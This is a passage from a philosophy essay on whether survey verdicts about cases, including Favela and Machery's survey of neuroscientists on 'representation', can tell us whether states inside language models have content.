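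But Mandelkern and Linzen could rely on a different result from 2004, when Machery and colleagues also used stories based on Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which nobody fits the description that speakers associate with a name. The Western students agreed with Kripke in about 62% of their answers and the Chinese students in 66%, so most answers in both groups allowed that people can talk about someone even if everything they believe about him is false. That is closer to what Mandelkern and Linzen need, because their argument starts from a man who knows nothing true about Peano. The evidence is modest, since Machery and colleagues suggest that the students may have been reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about nobody.

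### What scientists call a representation

If science should fix the concept of representation, it matters whether scientists have a definite concept. Favela and Machery (2023) examined this in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, where they analyzed survey answers from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. The participants read about experiments in which part of someone's brain became active when the person saw a face. They rated six descriptions of this activity on a seven-point scale. Three implied aboutness: the activity represents the face, is about it or identifies it. The other three were that the activity responds to the face, processes it or carries information about it.

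The great majority in all three fields said that cognition involves representations. But when they considered a particular case of brain activity in response to a face, the neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the face. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the face, processed it or carried information about it. It made little difference whether the activity was in a single neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but neuroscientists showed no clear effect of this kind.

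In another case, a brain area that responds to faces also responds, once, to a house. Neuroscientists tended to disagree that the area misrepresented the house, as did psychologists to a lesser extent, though Favela and Machery had expected the scientists to agree. Philosophers were less reluctant to speak of error. Natural signs such as tree rings can't be wrong, so Favela and Machery suspect that the scientists' concept of representation doesn't separate representations from such signs.

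This would be awkward for anyone who wants to explain mistakes using a concept of representation taken from scientific practice. The disjunction problem, for example, assumes that representations can be incorrect. If scientists' verdicts about brain areas set the standard, neuroscience would no longer support that assumption, although everyday judgments about mistaking a horse for a dog still would.

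However, the house example may have been a poor test. A single response could be a random burst of activity, and the story leaves out whether the person took the house for a face. Harding's test for misrepresentation in language models requires evidence of that kind. A scientist who won't call something misrepresentation without such evidence might have a stricter concept than the philosophers rather than a vaguer one.

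In a commentary, Richmond (2023) argues that the survey's design doesn't suit its goal and that its conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. It does seem possible to use a concept well in research without being able to apply it to a one-paragraph description. A doctor who understands pneumonia may be unable to diagnose it from a patient's temperature alone.

Favela and Machery originally considered either making the concept of representation more precise or dropping it and describing the brain in terms of causes and information. They later gave more weight to a third possibility, that the vagueness is useful. In the discussion *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Favela compares "representation" to "gene", whose loose meaning may help biologists from different fields talk to one another. Favela would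 still prefer to drop the term. Machery has become skeptical of reform because scientists tend to ignore or change the definitions that philosophers propose. Cao offers temperature as a counterexample, since the scientists who used that concept made it precise themselves. Machery replies that this took them hundreds of years.

Cao thinks neuroscientists can keep using the word "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation, as long as they don't claim that explaining one explains the other. In *What are we talking about?*, published in The Transmitter, Cao and others propose a catalog of the word's meanings, ranging from a correlation to a state that can be active when the thing it stands for is absent. They mention artificial networks whose units respond like cells in monkey visual cortex, and say it is unclear what calling these responses representations adds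 beyond saying that the network contains useful information.

The catalog seems to be the most useful proposal for research on language models. A researcher who reports only that a probe can read grammatical number from a model's activations could use the weakest entry, and nobody could then cite the result as evidence that the model was mistaken about the subject of a sentence. The catalog wouldn't determine which entry describes a given state.

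### Judgments about chatbots

Ordinary users are less hesitant than neuroscientists. Grzankowski and colleagues claim that many people who use language models ascribe some degree of mentality to them, citing surveys by Scott and colleagues (2023) and by Colombatto and Fleming (2024). They add that AI researchers also talk this way, for example when they ask whether a model knows what it knows. But Grzankowski and colleagues don't expect this to persuade a skeptic, since everyone who talks this way could be wrong.

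These judgments don't conflict with the neuroscientists' caution. You can be sure a friend believes Paris is in France without having any opinion about which of the friend's neurons represent Paris. Similarly, someone who says a chatbot understood a question hasn't said anything about its activations. So neither kind of survey shows what people would say about a state inside a language model.

### Does anyone rely on verdicts?

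Cappelen, who later defended the Whole Hog Thesis with Dever, argues in *X-Phi without Intuitions?* that surveys of this kind challenge a method philosophers don't use. He argues that philosophers support their judgments about cases with reasons and don't rely on spontaneous reactions.

One of his examples is a case from the philosopher Stewart Cohen. At an airport, Smith looks at his itinerary and says he knows that the plane stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have an important meeting there, worry about a misprint and conclude that he doesn't really know. Cohen gives arguments for his verdict. One is that if the itinerary were enough for Smith to know, Mary and John should be able to say that they know the plane stops in Chicago but need to check further, which makes little sense. Surveying how many students agree with Mary and John wouldn't show whether Cohen's argument is any good.

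Experimental philosophers reply that they are testing judgments about cases, whether or not anyone calls these "intuitions". Critics also say that Cappelen refutes only certain theories of intuition, such as the theory that intuitions never rest on reasons. We could instead take familiar examples, such as the judgment that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, and ask what makes them trustworthy.

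Both sides seem to be right about some cases. Davidson had reasons for denying thoughts to Swampman that didn't depend on the story, as Cappelen would expect. But when Kripke considered whether ordinary speakers who say "Gödel" are referring to Schmidt, he answered, "We simply are not." He had other arguments against description theories, but here he relied on his verdict about the case.

If Cappelen is right about a case, its verdict matters less on both readings. On the constraint reading, a concept of representation would have to respect the reasons for the verdict, and someone who rejected those reasons could reject the verdict too. On the evidence reading, we should weigh the reasons, and adding the verdict as further evidence would count the same support twice. Agreement or disagreement in surveys would not change how well supported the verdict is.

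Cappelen can't dismiss surveys so easily when it comes to chatbots, because he and Dever rely heavily on what ordinary users think. Those users are observing a real system, while a student who reads about Gödel is only imagining a case. We would still want to know how reliable the users' judgments are.

### What disagreement does to each reading

Stich and Tobia explain in *Intuition and Its Critics* that philosophers use verdicts as evidence either about a concept in someone's head or about the thing itself, such as what knowledge is. If two groups disagree about a case, they might have different concepts, and then their verdicts could be good evidence about those concepts. But if both groups are judging the same thing, at least one is wrong.

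Lasting disagreement about a case is a problem for the constraint reading whether people have different concepts of representation or share one. Suppose 70% of people say that the chance model, the accidental copy of a trained model, represents nothing, while 30% say that it represents something, and neither group changes its mind on reflection. If the groups have different concepts, the majority's verdict limits only the majority's concept, and a defender of the constraint reading would have to explain why we should use that concept to describe language models. If the groups share one concept, some people are misapplying it, and we need a way to tell which verdicts to trust, which means treating verdicts as evidence.

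Disagreement does less harm on the evidence reading, because evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose 60% of people would deny content to a system that has none, and 40% would deny it to a system that has some. If you start with even odds and one person denies that a system has content, the probability that it has none becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

A denial also raised the probability to 0.6 in the earlier example, where the two percentages were 90% and 60%. So a verdict that divides people can be as informative as one that nearly everyone shares, if much of the agreement comes from an inclination people would have whatever the truth was.

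Some findings raise doubts about both readings. Stich and Tobia report that the order in which people read cases affects their moral verdicts, but whether a concept applies to a case can't depend on that order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers were no less susceptible to this effect than other people, even though most of them already knew the cases. Order could also affect philosophers' verdicts about content, although moral cases may provoke stronger feelings than Swampman does.

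### From people and animals to language models

Anyone who treats verdicts as evidence about language models also has to say where the two percentages come from. We can check many of our judgments about people and animals. If we think someone misread a sign, for example, we can ask what they saw or watch where they go. But we can't test our verdicts on language models already known to have or lack content, because whether they have it is what's in dispute.

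Grzankowski and colleagues quote an argument from Harnad that might justify carrying our verdicts over. If you had exchanged letters with a pen pal all your life, you would be sure they had a mind, even if you had never met. Harnad concludes that it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that could write the same letters. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that we have less evidence about a hidden pen pal than about someone we meet, but they think we should ascribe a mind unless we have a special reason not to.

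I don't think the pen pal case shows that our verdicts are reliable for machines. As with Cappelen and Dever's figure of 99%, we may have been right in the past only because we were dealing with people. Someone who attributes a mind to anything that writes fluently will attribute one to a fluent machine whether or not it has one. Someone who instead denies minds to anything without a living body has been right about books and calculators, but will deny one to every language model, whatever is going on inside it. In both cases the two percentages are equal, so the verdict is no evidence.

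We could at least test whether people's verdicts depend on facts that researchers can establish. For example, experimenters could describe to people two language models whose activations carry the same information about grammatical number. Removing that information makes one model produce the wrong verb forms but has no effect on the other. If people were equally willing to say that both models represent the number of the subject, their verdicts would not help us decide which states a model uses.

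Favela and Machery ran a similar study about brains. Some participants learned only that activity in a brain area correlated with seeing faces. Others also learned that the area was connected to a larger network for recognizing faces. Favela and Machery found no evidence that the added information affected how willing participants were to say that the activity represented a face. Participants may have thought that a correlation was enough, or they may have been unsure in both cases. Either way, the kind of difference that Harding's condition on use is meant to capture had no detectable effect on their verdicts.
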